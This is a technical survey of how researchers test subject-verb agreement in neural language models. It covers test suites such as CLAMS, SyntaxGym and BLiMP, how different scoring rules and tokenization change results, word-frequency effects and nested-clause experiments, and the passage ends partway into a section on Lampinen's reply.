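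| Rule the model follows | PP | Complement | SRC | ORC, main verb | ORC, inner verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always singular | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nearest noun | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| First noun | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Nearest noun that does not follow a preposition | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Nearest noun for the first verb, first noun for the second | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
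| First noun, starting afresh after "said", "thought" or "knew" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| True subject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first two columns confirm that a prepositional phrase exposes "agree with the nearest noun" and a sentential complement exposes "agree with the first noun". Neither exposes the shortcut "agree with the nearest noun that doesn't follow a preposition", which correctly picks "farmer" in "the farmer near the parents" and "officer" in "the bankers knew the officer". That shortcut fails on "The officers that love the skater smile", where it picks "skater" instead of "officers".

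No single construction exposes all six shortcuts. Testing both verbs of an object relative clause exposes five, each of which gets at least one of the two verbs wrong half the time. The sixth matches the first verb with the nearest noun and the second verb with the first noun. It is right for "The farmer that the parents love swims" but wrong for "The farmer near the parents smiles", because it matches the only verb with "parents".

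The scores for each construction are much more informative than the averages. A model could average 90 percent over the five columns while relying on a shortcut that is no better than guessing in one of them. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 57, 99, 56, 50 and 84 percent in these columns, which is closest to the row for the nearest noun. People scored 85, 93, 88, 85 and 78 percent, which is consistent with choosing the verb by the true subject and making some errors.

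Perfect scores on every test would not prove that a model uses one general rule, because it could have learned a separate rule for each of the five patterns. Sentences with several nested clauses, which researchers studied from 2021, are one way to test this.

### The same constructions in other languages

Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, translated seven of the constructions into French, German, Hebrew and Russian. Their test suite, CLAMS, comes with a small program for writing what they call attribute-varying grammars. In their notation, simple agreement could look like this:

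```
vary: V[]
S[]  → the author V[s]
V[s] → laughs
V[p] → laugh
```

The brackets hold attributes, here singular or plural. The sentence pattern requires a singular verb, but the first line makes the program try the other forms of V as well. One file therefore produces both halves of each pair, such as "the author laughs" marked as true and "the author laugh" marked as false. A symbol such as V can produce only words, not other symbols, so recursion is impossible.

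Mueller and colleagues left out the sentential complement because "The bankers knew the officer smiles" relies on English letting speakers drop "that". Of their seven constructions, only the one that tests the verb inside an object relative clause can detect a model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun.

They trained LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each language. Accuracy is again in percent.

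| | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63 | 74 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 60 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | 55 | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 |
| Average of all seven constructions | 77 | 83 | 90 | 88 | 85 |

English had the lowest average, so testing English alone would have underestimated what LSTMs can learn. Mueller and colleagues had expected languages with more word endings to be easier, because endings give more clues to sentence structure, and the results mostly agree. German did better than its endings alone would predict, possibly because its articles show whether a noun is a subject or an object. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only five languages. An LSTM trained on all five together had a lower average in each language than the LSTM trained on that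 language alone, even though it had five times as much text.

Mueller and colleagues also reprint scores that Goldberg, a co-author of the 2016 study, obtained in 2019 for the English version of BERT on Marvin and Linzen's sentences. BERT averaged 89 percent over the ten agreement constructions. It also scored 89 percent on agreement across an object relative clause, where the LSTM had scored 50 percent. None of its ten scores was below 79 percent, so it was not applying any one of the shortcuts in the table throughout. The comparison with the LSTM is not quite fair, because BERT also receives the words after the blank, and a full stop there is a clue that the missing verb belongs to the main clause. Goldberg also dropped the pairs whose verbs were missing from BERT's vocabulary.

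Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*, built a larger suite for German alone. They wrote context-free grammars by hand and generated 13,002 sentences in 14 groups, 12 of them for subject-verb agreement, from only 88 different words and their inflected forms. Most of the groups follow Marvin and Linzen, but some test constructions that English lacks. In "Diese Romane empfahl der Autor" ("The author recommended these novels"), the object comes first and the subject last. If a model agrees with the first noun, or with the noun before the verb, it goes wrong whenever subject and object differ in number. (The test can use the past tense because German verbs mark number there too.)

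The better of two German BERT models scored 80 percent on these sentences, 90 percent across a prepositional phrase and 92 percent across an object relative clause. Its weak point was long verb coordination, where it scored 59 percent, while the English BERT had scored 98 percent on the corresponding English sentences. The German model was right every time the subject was singular, so nearly all its errors must have come from plural subjects. The German and English scores are not fully comparable, because Zaczynska and colleagues scored whole sentences without hiding the verb.

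### SyntaxGym and BLiMP

Two larger English collections appeared at about the same time, but only a small part of each tested agreement. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) presents 34 test suites, three of which test agreement with material from Marvin and Linzen. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) put suites of this kind on a website where others could add tests and models.

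A SyntaxGym item consists of four sentences, which form two pairs. In this example the correct verb comes first, and every sentence ends with "many people":

```
The farmer near the clerks    knows / know
The farmers near the clerk    know / knows
```

To get the item right, a model must give the correct verb the higher probability in both pairs, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. The rules "always singular" and "agree with the nearest noun" both score zero, which makes them much easier to detect. But the stricter scoring does not make up for the missing constructions. "Agree with the first noun" still scores 100 percent, and the other two agreement suites, which use relative clauses, also test only the main verb.

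Each suite typically has only 20 to 30 items, so one item changes the score by three to five percentage points. Gauthier and colleagues accept this because they want native speakers to design the items carefully, and they consider many constructions too difficult to generate with a grammar. Agreement is one of the easier cases, as the earlier templates had shown.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on between 1 and 42 million words. The kind of network affected the average score across all the suites more than the amount of text did, but the networks trained on the least text did poorly on agreement. The study found no simple relationship between perplexity and the average score. Gulordava and colleagues had compared 68 versions of the same kind of network and found a clear relationship in English, with a correlation of −0.78 between perplexity and agreement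 accuracy. Perplexity may therefore be a reasonable guide to agreement among similar models but a poor one across different designs.

In BLiMP, six of the 67 sets test subject-verb agreement. Warstadt and colleagues drew on a much larger vocabulary than Marvin and Linzen, who used fewer than 200 items. Four of the six sets have no attractor and differ in whether the noun has a regular plural. The other two put an attractor after the subject, in a phrase such as "the sister of the doctors" or in a relative clause. Average accuracy over the six sets was as follows:

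| 5-gram | Transformer-XL | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.3% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |

The average gives little weight to attractors. A model that got the four easy sets right and guessed on the other two would score 83 percent, more than the LSTM did. In all six sets the subject is the first noun of the sentence, so a model that always matched the verb to the first noun would score 100 percent. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues criticise BLiMP's templates in general for producing sentences with little structural variety, and the agreement sets are a clear example.

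### Scores in 2025 and 2026

These results are for older models, and the easier sets no longer separate current ones. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) tests whether models judge sentences better after reading an explanation of the relevant grammar rule. Accuracy on BLiMP's four agreement sets without attractors was between 98 and 100 percent before the explanation and 100 percent after it. The models had to say which sentence was grammatical, which is a different method from comparing probabilities.

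Small models have improved as well. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews models trained on about as many words as a child hears. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 86 percent on the whole of BLiMP, and the best trained on 10 million scored 81 percent. In Warstadt and colleagues' original test, an LSTM trained on about 90 million words scored 69.8 percent, and GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored 81.5 percent. The newer models went through their training text several times. The scores also cover all 67 sets, so they do not show how much agreement itself improved.

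Researchers now often assume that models do well on these suites and use the sentences for other purposes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that language models reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They use BLiMP and sentences from Linzen, Gulordava and SyntaxGym to find the parts of seven models that respond to grammatical errors. *Beyond Patching* uses BLiMP's relative-clause set in a similar way, with sentence beginnings such as "These students who loved the Borgias". Michaelov and Arnett are more cautious, noting that models learn simple agreement early and from modest amounts of text but still have trouble with complex structures that people also find hard.

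Researchers have also returned to corpus sentences for languages for which nobody has written a suitable grammar. Jumelet and colleagues took minimal pairs from treebanks, finding 1.4 million candidates before balancing them. The pairs cover subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Most come from Indo-European languages, partly because these have the most treebanks.

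## How the choice of words and the scoring rule change the result

In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles". It scored 89 percent with the verbs from Marvin and Linzen's templates, but 65 percent with a list of 1,265 verbs in the same kind of sentence. The rule that turns probabilities into a score can matter as much as the choice of verbs.

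### One set of probabilities, several scores

Newman illustrates the problem with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" and an imaginary model that knows only four verb forms. The first row of the table gives Newman's probabilities. The second row adds invented probabilities for a singular subject with a plural attractor.

| Beginning | are | is | exist | exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
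| The keys to the cabinet | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A single-verb comparison uses the singular and plural forms of one verb. With "be", the model gives the plural form a higher probability than the singular for both "the keys" (0.60 against 0.05) and "the key" (0.45 against 0.30). Only the first is correct, so its accuracy is 50 percent.

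A whole-sentence comparison also counts the probability of the words after the verb. Suppose "on the table" has a probability of 0.02 after the correct form of "be" and 0.01 after the incorrect one. In the sentence about the key, the product is now 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 for "is" and 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 for "are", so the model prefers "is" and scores 100 percent. The two scoring rules usually agree, but they can give different results when the verb forms are close in probability or the later words fit one of them much better.

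Newman and colleagues describe a case where the later words help. After "The officer", GPT-2 may give "experience" a high probability because the text could continue "experience is overwhelming", with "experience" as a noun. A single-verb comparison counts this as a preference for the wrong verb. In a comparison of "The officer experiences joy" with "The officer experience joy", the low probability of "joy" after a noun works against the mistake. (The problem doesn't arise when a phrase or clause stands between subject and verb.)

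A joint criterion, like SyntaxGym's, gives credit only if the model is right about both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. In single-verb comparisons, the model in the table fails this criterion with both "be" and "exist" because it prefers "are" and "exists" whether the subject is singular or plural. With "exist", for example, it is right about "the key" but wrong about "the keys".

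*Learning from Context* (2026) applies a joint criterion to diffusion models, which generate text by restoring a corrupted version of it. A model must prefer the right verb both in the original sentence and after the subject's number is changed. Changing "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" should change the preferred verb to "are", but the model also receives a noisy trace of the original "is". A model that relied entirely on this trace would always be right about the original sentence and never about the changed one, so its joint score would be zero.

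A joint score can't be calculated from ordinary accuracy alone, because it also depends on whether the model's errors fall on the same items. A model that is right in 90 percent of all pairs is right about both versions in 80 to 90 percent of the items. At 75 percent accuracy, the range is 50 to 75 percent.

Newman and colleagues propose two measures that use many verbs for each sentence beginning:

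```
equally weighted = share of verbs with P(correct form) > P(incorrect form)

model-weighted   =            Σ P(correct form)
                   ---------------------------------------
                   Σ [ P(correct form) + P(incorrect form) ]
```

The sums run over all the verbs. For "the keys", the equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model is right about "be" and wrong about "exist", and the model-weighted score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. For "the key", both scores are 0.5.

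The equally weighted measure tests whether a model can make any given verb agree with its subject. The model-weighted measure estimates how often the verbs the model writes would be correct, so a few high-probability verbs can determine the result. If a model is right about three verbs that hold 90 percent of the probability and wrong about 997 others, it scores 90 percent on the model-weighted measure and 0.3 percent on the equally weighted one. *Beyond Patching* also adds up the probabilities over its verb list, so its results depend mostly on the verbs to which its models assign high probability.

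The real scores differ less dramatically. These are for GPT-2, in percent:

| Sentences | Template verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Sentential complement | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Across an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| BLiMP agreement sets | 91 | 75 | 82 |

Tests that used template verbs mostly overstated how systematic the models were. Verbs to which the models assigned low probability caused much of the difference. When an object relative clause separated the subject from its verb, BERT scored over 94 percent on verbs in the top 90 percent of its probability distribution, but under 80 percent on those in the bottom 0.001 percent.

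A small verb list can also make a model look worse than it is. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the template's verbs are "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT gets the form of "like" wrong. But its most probable verb is "meets", which is correct and has a probability of 20 percent, compared with 5 percent for "meet".

### A model that always prefers the singular

Some real models lean towards the singular, as Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that three recent models also treat the singular as the default. Suppose a model always gives the singular form of a verb a higher probability than the plural, and half of the subjects are singular. The table compares its scores with those of the model in the worked example.

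| Scoring rule | Model in the example | Always prefers the singular |
|---|---|---|
| Single verb, "be" | 50% | 50% |
| Whole sentence, "be" | 100% | 50% |
| Joint, single verb | 0% | 0% |
| Joint, whole sentence | 100% | 0% |
| Equally weighted | 50% | 50% |
| Model-weighted | 60% | 50%, if the subject has no influence |

The whole-sentence figures for the second model assume that the later words never reverse its preference. The model-weighted score depends on how strong the preference is. Let s be the share of the probability on singular forms after a singular subject, and t the same share after a plural subject. The score is (s + 1 − t)/2. If s and t are equal, the score is 50 percent. If s is 0.95 and t is 0.55, the score is 70 percent, although the model still chooses the singular every time. The subject's number affects the probabilities in such a model without changing its choice,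 and this effect shows up only in the model-weighted score.

All these figures apply only to a balanced test, and sentences from a corpus are not balanced. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that always guessing the more common verb number is right 66.9 percent of the time on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. Guessing the number that usually follows the last word before the verb is right 84.7 percent of the time.

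### Verbs that a model splits into pieces

Language models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which a model might split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The singular and plural forms of a verb can therefore have different numbers of tokens, which can make a single-verb comparison unreliable.

Suppose a model has a token for "admire" but splits "admires" into "admire" and "s". After "The farmer near the pilots", it gives "admire" a probability of 0.010 as the next token, and then gives "s" a probability of 0.8. The probability of "admires" is 0.010 × 0.8 = 0.008. A script that compares this with 0.010 will score the plural higher after any subject, because a word can't be more probable than its own first token. But the 0.010 includes the cases in which "s" follows. The complete word "admire"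 has a probability of only 0.010 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the model gives the correct form four times the probability of the incorrect one. The tester has to include the token after the verb, which shows whether the word has ended, or compare whole sentences.

BERT and similar models are also harder to test because they may not give a joint probability for several blanks at once. Newman and colleagues therefore kept only verbs whose two forms are both single tokens, which reduced their list from 3,562 verbs to 980 for one version of BERT. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* also uses only single-token verbs. This restriction makes a test easier because it mostly removes rare verbs, which tokenizers tend to split.

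Dividing a sentence's log probability by its number of tokens to correct for length can give the incorrect sentence the higher score even when the correct one has the higher total. Suppose the other five tokens of a sentence have a total log probability of −20. The correct verb is one token with a log probability of −4, and the incorrect verb is two tokens with −4.5 and −0.3. The correct sentence has the higher total, −24 against −24.8, but the incorrect one has the higher average, −3.54 against −4, because the verb's easily predicted second token raises the average.

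In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych scored 19 models on template-generated sentence pairs, using both the total log probability of each sentence and the average per token. Average accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 95.1 percent with totals and 88.6 percent with per-token averages. Per-token averages are more useful for comparing unrelated sentences of different lengths. When Hu and colleagues (2025) tried five methods of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a pooled set, these averages were among the better ones.

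### Asking the model for a judgement

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) directly asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight phenomena, and asked about each sentence ten times. The models answered correctly 57 percent of the time and often gave different answers to the same question. They answered yes about 75 percent of the time, and none was better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that it is doubtful that such models can serve as theories of human language.

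The results were less bad for agreement. Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences was above chance for only one of the eight phenomena, plural attraction, in which a nearby plural noun affects agreement.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied by writing a minimally different counterpart for each sentence and comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two. By this measure, the models were right nearly every time, except on center embedding, where people had also scored below 50 percent. They also repeated the questions with the instructions Dentella's human participants had received, which were to answer with one of two letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than people, while the two older models remained near chance. Part of the original result therefore came from the wording of the question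 and the age of the models.

The two sides had also given the models tasks of different difficulty, since choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already separated these factors. They tested six models on 735 items from SyntaxGym and BLiMP in three ways: by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, by asking about each sentence separately, and by showing both and asking which was better. Models that were above chance did better when shown both sentences than when asked about each separately, but comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results.

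Their explanation is that a question also tests whether a model can report its own probabilities. To answer "What word is most likely to come next?", a model must report which word it gives the highest probability, and its training doesn't guarantee that it can. The answers matched the probabilities less closely as the questions moved further from simple next-word prediction. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned agreement.

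There are still reasons to ask models questions. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), a follow-up to Dentella's study, defends this as a way to compare what models and people produce. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 rated English causative sentences on a five-point scale and its ratings closely matched those of adults. For many commercial models, questions are the only option because the developers don't release the probabilities.

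Babarytskyi and colleagues found that the order of the two sentences can determine the answer. They labelled the sentences with letters, asked which one was standard Ukrainian, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of their 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 percent of pairs. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so these models were nearly always choosing the same letter. The four models with the most consistent answers had all been trained to follow instructions. In three of these four, asking the model was about as accurate as comparing the probabilities it gave the sentences, so the gap that Hu and Levy reported does not appear in every model.

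They conclude that a score from an inconsistent model mostly reflects answer position. This is too pessimistic for their own scores, which average the model's preference over both orders. Suppose the letter A has an advantage of 3 in log probability and the correct sentence has an advantage of 1. The correct sentence leads by 4 when it is A and trails by 2 when it is B. The model chooses A both times, but the average is +1 in favour of the correct sentence. One of their models scored 84.6 percent this way, although only 19 percent of its answers were consistent. That score probably contains information about grammar that testing in only one order would not have revealed.

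### What a difference in probability means

Comparing probabilities needs a justification too. The 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues derives one from its distinction between a sentence's message and its grammaticality:

```
P(sentence) = Σ P(message) × P(g | message) × P(sentence | message, g)
```

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g, which indicate whether the message is expressed correctly or incorrectly. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. The correct sentence for a message m has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε), and the same sentence with one particular error has a probability of about P(m) × ε × (1 − ε)/K. The ratio of the two is K/ε, which doesn't depend on the message. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the correct sentence is a thousand times as probable as the one with the error, however strange the message is.

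This simple version treats all errors as equally likely, but some agreement errors are more common than others. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table". A model that imitates human writing accurately should therefore prefer "is" less strongly after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet". It will still choose "is" as long as most writers do.

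Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated. Pairs with larger differences in log probability also tended to have larger differences in people's ratings.

Leivada, one of Dentella's co-authors, objects that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, so a model that needs one differs from them. The theory explains why you can't tell from a single probability whether a sentence is grammatical, but it doesn't show that models make an absolute distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues looked for such a distinction by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using ordinary sentences and scrambled copies. The classifier separated grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones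 better than probability did. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, comparing probabilities was more accurate in all four models they tested. So far, there is no clear reason to stop comparing probabilities for agreement pairs.

### Common and rare verbs

In theory, a sentence's content should not affect the result, but in practice models make more errors with some words than with others. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so they could count how often it had seen each word. They tested it on Wikipedia sentences and on nonce sentences, which they made by combining 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames. Each combination had a singular and a plural version, which gave 7,526,400 sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect".

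BERT made errors on 3.2 percent of the Wikipedia sentences and 16.8 percent of the nonce sentences. Its error rate on nonce sentences was only slightly higher when the subject and verb had never occurred together in its training text (17.6 percent) than when they had (15.6 percent). Memorizing particular subject-verb pairs therefore can't explain most of its success.

The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered much more. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats". BERT made errors on 2.2 percent of the nonce sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one. The error rate rose to 62.5 percent, worse than guessing, when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common.

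Wei and colleagues then controlled verb frequencies directly. They removed all sentences with 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back fixed numbers of those sentences and trained new models. Errors fell as a verb became more common, even when its two forms were equally frequent. BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. Errors rose when the competing form became more common. In those cases, BERT chose the more common form even though its activations still contained enough information for a classifier to identify whether the correct form was singular or plural.

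When one form of a verb is dominant, a model can thus produce the same pattern as the always-singular model, succeeding on one kind of subject and failing on the other. Testing each verb with both kinds of subject will reveal this, especially with a joint criterion.

*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, August 2026) tested whether a model does better with rare words if it can look up examples. The system stores contexts from the training text, each with the word that came next. At each prediction, it finds the 16 most similar stored contexts and gives their next words a weight of 25 percent and the model's own prediction 75 percent. The table gives the percent accuracy on subject-verb agreement by the average frequency of a sentence's content words.

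| Model | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96 | 90 | 71 |
| GPT-2 XL with retrieval | 95 | 89 | 83 |
| Small GPT-2 trained on child-directed speech | 91 | 82 | 60 |
| The same with retrieval | 90 | 83 | 76 |

Retrieval cut the gap between common and rare words roughly in half, from 25 points to 12 in the larger model and from 31 to 14 in the smaller one. Examples with a similar structure helped most, while those chosen only for similar meaning mostly did not help. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the size of the gap may be different in newer ones.

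### Invented nouns

An invented noun is the extreme case of low frequency, because the model has never encountered it with any verb. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, published in September 2026, taught two models of 2 and 4 billion parameters the words "[wug]" and "[wugs]". ("Wug" comes from Berko's 1958 experiments with children.) Each word was a single new token, so its spelling gave the models no information that "[wugs]" was "[wug]" with an -s. Training changed only the internal representations of these two tokens.

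Some versions learned the words from short texts that showed which was plural. Others learned from pictures of one or more creatures, with captions that were the same for both words. The new words then replaced the real subjects in the 2,800 test pairs, which have 0 to 3 attractors.

Accuracy fell as the number of attractors grew and was lower than with real nouns, but it stayed above chance at all four attractor counts. This was true even for the versions that had learned from pictures, where no text had linked "[wugs]" to a plural verb. The models must therefore have connected the new words to something more general than a list of familiar noun-verb pairs. The attractors and verbs were all real words, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle an invented verb.

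### Plausible words or random ones

The argument for random words is that familiar word combinations can give away the answer. Real sentences also contain other clues, such as plural determiners and other plural verbs, so Wei and colleagues chose nonce frames in which only the subject showed which verb form was correct.

The argument for plausible words is that an error in a nonsensical sentence may have little to do with agreement. People also made more errors on Gulordava's nonce sentences. Choosing words at random brings in rare verbs and verbs with one dominant form, so a low score can reflect weak knowledge of the words rather than of the structure. The increase in errors from 3.2 to 16.8 percent in Wei's study does not measure how much BERT relied on meaning, because the nonce sentences also lacked the extra clues and had different verbs.

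Newman and colleagues compromised by using plausible sentence beginnings with a long list of verbs, some of which don't fit. A generator can also fill the same template in two ways, once with words that fit together and once with the same words shuffled among the sentences. Both sets then have the same word frequencies and structure, so any difference in accuracy comes from how well the words fit together.

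### Fresh words against leaked test items

Developers train models on internet text, so a model may have been trained on published test sentences. Hu and Levy worried about this with a set of sentences that had been public since 2018. For their word-prediction experiment, they added 222 items from March 2023 news articles, which were too recent to be in the models' training data.

A researcher can make a new test from a grammar by replacing the word lists and running the generator again. The sentence structures stay the same, and the correct answers are still known. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* also replaces words, but to check whether its findings depend on particular ones. It keeps its prepositional-phrase template and repeats the test once with 13 new subject nouns and once with 36 new verb pairs.

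If the old word lists are long, a new random sample from them may be enough to avoid repeating the published test sentences. Two random samples of 1,000 from Wei's 7.5 million sentences would share about 0.13 sentences on average. New word lists also protect against a model that has learned which verb form goes with a particular noun in the published test.

A model may score lower on the new version because the old one had leaked or because the new words are harder. The new words should match the old ones in overall frequency, in the relative frequency of their singular and plural forms, and in number of tokens. Running both versions on a model older than the published test can also help, as GPT-2 is older than BLiMP. If a recent model falls from 99 to 93 percent and GPT-2 falls from 89 to 84, the new words are probably harder, and a leak would explain little of the recent model's drop. If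 GPT-2's score stays the same, a leak is more likely.

Using new words doesn't make the sentence pattern less familiar to a model. A model trained on thousands of sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles" may have learned that in this pattern the verb agrees with the second word, and it will then do well with any nouns and verbs. To detect this, the researcher also has to change the grammar's rules, for example by adding an adjective before the subject or another phrase after it.

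## From 2021: nested clauses and the limits of recursion

Nested clauses make it harder for a model to rely on a separate rule for each sentence pattern, because two or more subjects can appear before any of their verbs. Marvin and Linzen had tested a single nested clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) added a further phrase inside that clause. Its results started a dispute about whether models or people are better at such sentences.

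### Short and long nesting

Lakretz and colleagues generated Italian sentences of four types. These are English translations of their examples:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids |
| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

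In the nested types, the inner subject and verb stand between the outer subject, "son", and the outer verb, "avoids". "Short" and "long" refer only to the distance between the inner subject and its verb. In the successive types, "says" directly follows "son", so a reader no longer needs to remember the first subject's number when the second subject appears.

Every noun could be singular or plural, which gives four combinations for two nouns and eight for three. With S for singular and P for plural, "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid" is PSP. The inner verb, "loves", has to be singular to agree with "girl", although the other two nouns are plural.

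A model can get both verbs right in "The son that the boy observes avoids" by matching the first verb with the nearest noun and the second verb with the first noun. In the long nested type, this shortcut matches "loves" with "fathers" instead of "girl", so it fails whenever those two nouns differ in number.

### An Italian network and 61 students

Lakretz and colleagues had reason to expect errors on the inner verb. In earlier work on an English LSTM, they had switched off its 1,300 units one at a time. Only two mattered much for agreement across an intervening phrase, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Other units also stored number, but each new noun or verb overwrote it. The Italian LSTM, from Gulordava and colleagues, worked similarly. If its few long-range units were storing the number of "son", they could not also store the number of "girl".

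The network made almost no errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences it made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, especially on the inner verb. With short nesting it still did better than chance. With long nesting it got the inner verb wrong most of the time, usually by giving it the number of the outer subject. Distance can't explain these errors, since the inner verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is to its own.

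The researchers then tested 61 Italian psychology students. Each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed an error. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had one verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers that could contain other kinds of error. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the students saw whether their answer was correct.

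Like the network, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differed in number. With long nesting, they stayed just above chance on the inner verb (p = 0.028), which the network did not. The extra phrase had increased the effect of mismatched subjects for the network, but it did not do so significantly for the students. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network lacks genuine recursive processing, but allowed that the difference might be one of degree, with networks managing one long dependency at a time and people managing two but failing at three.

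The human result is weaker than it looks, because the error rates count only the wrong verbs that students missed. Someone who answered "incorrect" to 60 percent of the sentences without reading them would catch 60 percent of the wrong verbs. Up to two thirds of the sentences contained some kind of error, so the students had reason to lean towards that answer. (The researchers report errors on acceptable sentences separately, since a false alarm does not reveal which verb the student objected to.)

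### Transformers and three extra words

Most current language models are transformers. An LSTM carries forward a running summary of the sentence, whereas a transformer can draw on every earlier word directly and learns how much weight to give each one. It should therefore have less trouble holding two subjects at once. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested this with English sentence beginnings such as these:

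```
Short nested:  The keys that the man holds are
Long nested:   The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are
```

The models tested were four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of RoBERTa (a model that fills in blanks, like BERT), and an LSTM for comparison. On short nesting, the largest GPT-2 was close to perfect on both verbs. The smaller versions got up to 20 percent of outer verbs wrong when the subjects differed in number, and the LSTM got more than 20 percent wrong in all four combinations of singular and plural subjects.

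With "near the cabinet" added, all the models still did better than chance on the outer verb, but each fell below chance on the inner verb for at least one combination. The table compares these combinations with those that simple rules would get wrong.

| Rule or model | Inner verb wrong, or mostly wrong |
|---|---|
| Agree with the nearest noun | SSP, SPS, PSP, PPS |
| Agree with the first noun | SPS, SPP, PSS, PSP |
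| Agree with the majority of the three nouns | SPS, PSP |
| LSTM | SPS, PSP |
| RoBERTa | SPS, PSP |
| GPT-2 | PSP |

The models' failures fit the majority rule better than either single-noun rule, because they occur where both other nouns differ in number from the inner subject. GPT-2 failed only when those two nouns were plural, which is consistent with its general bias towards plural verbs. The plural form of an English verb is also the infinitive, and often a noun, so it is much more common in text than the form ending in -s. Wei and colleagues had found that when BERT makes an error, it tends to choose the more common form of the verb.

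A model that was always wrong on PSP and always right on the other seven combinations would still average 87.5 percent.

Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers' syntactic processing is brittle compared with people's. However, the people looked for errors in Italian sentences, while these models chose between two verb forms in English ones. The study also included two Italian transformers, but these scored below chance even on the outer verb of short nested sentences. The researchers suspect that these two models had too little training.

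### Lampinen's reply

In 2024, Lampinen objected that the people in this comparison had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence. Lampinen then tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, giving them either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) and *Language Models as Models of Language* both describe the experiment.

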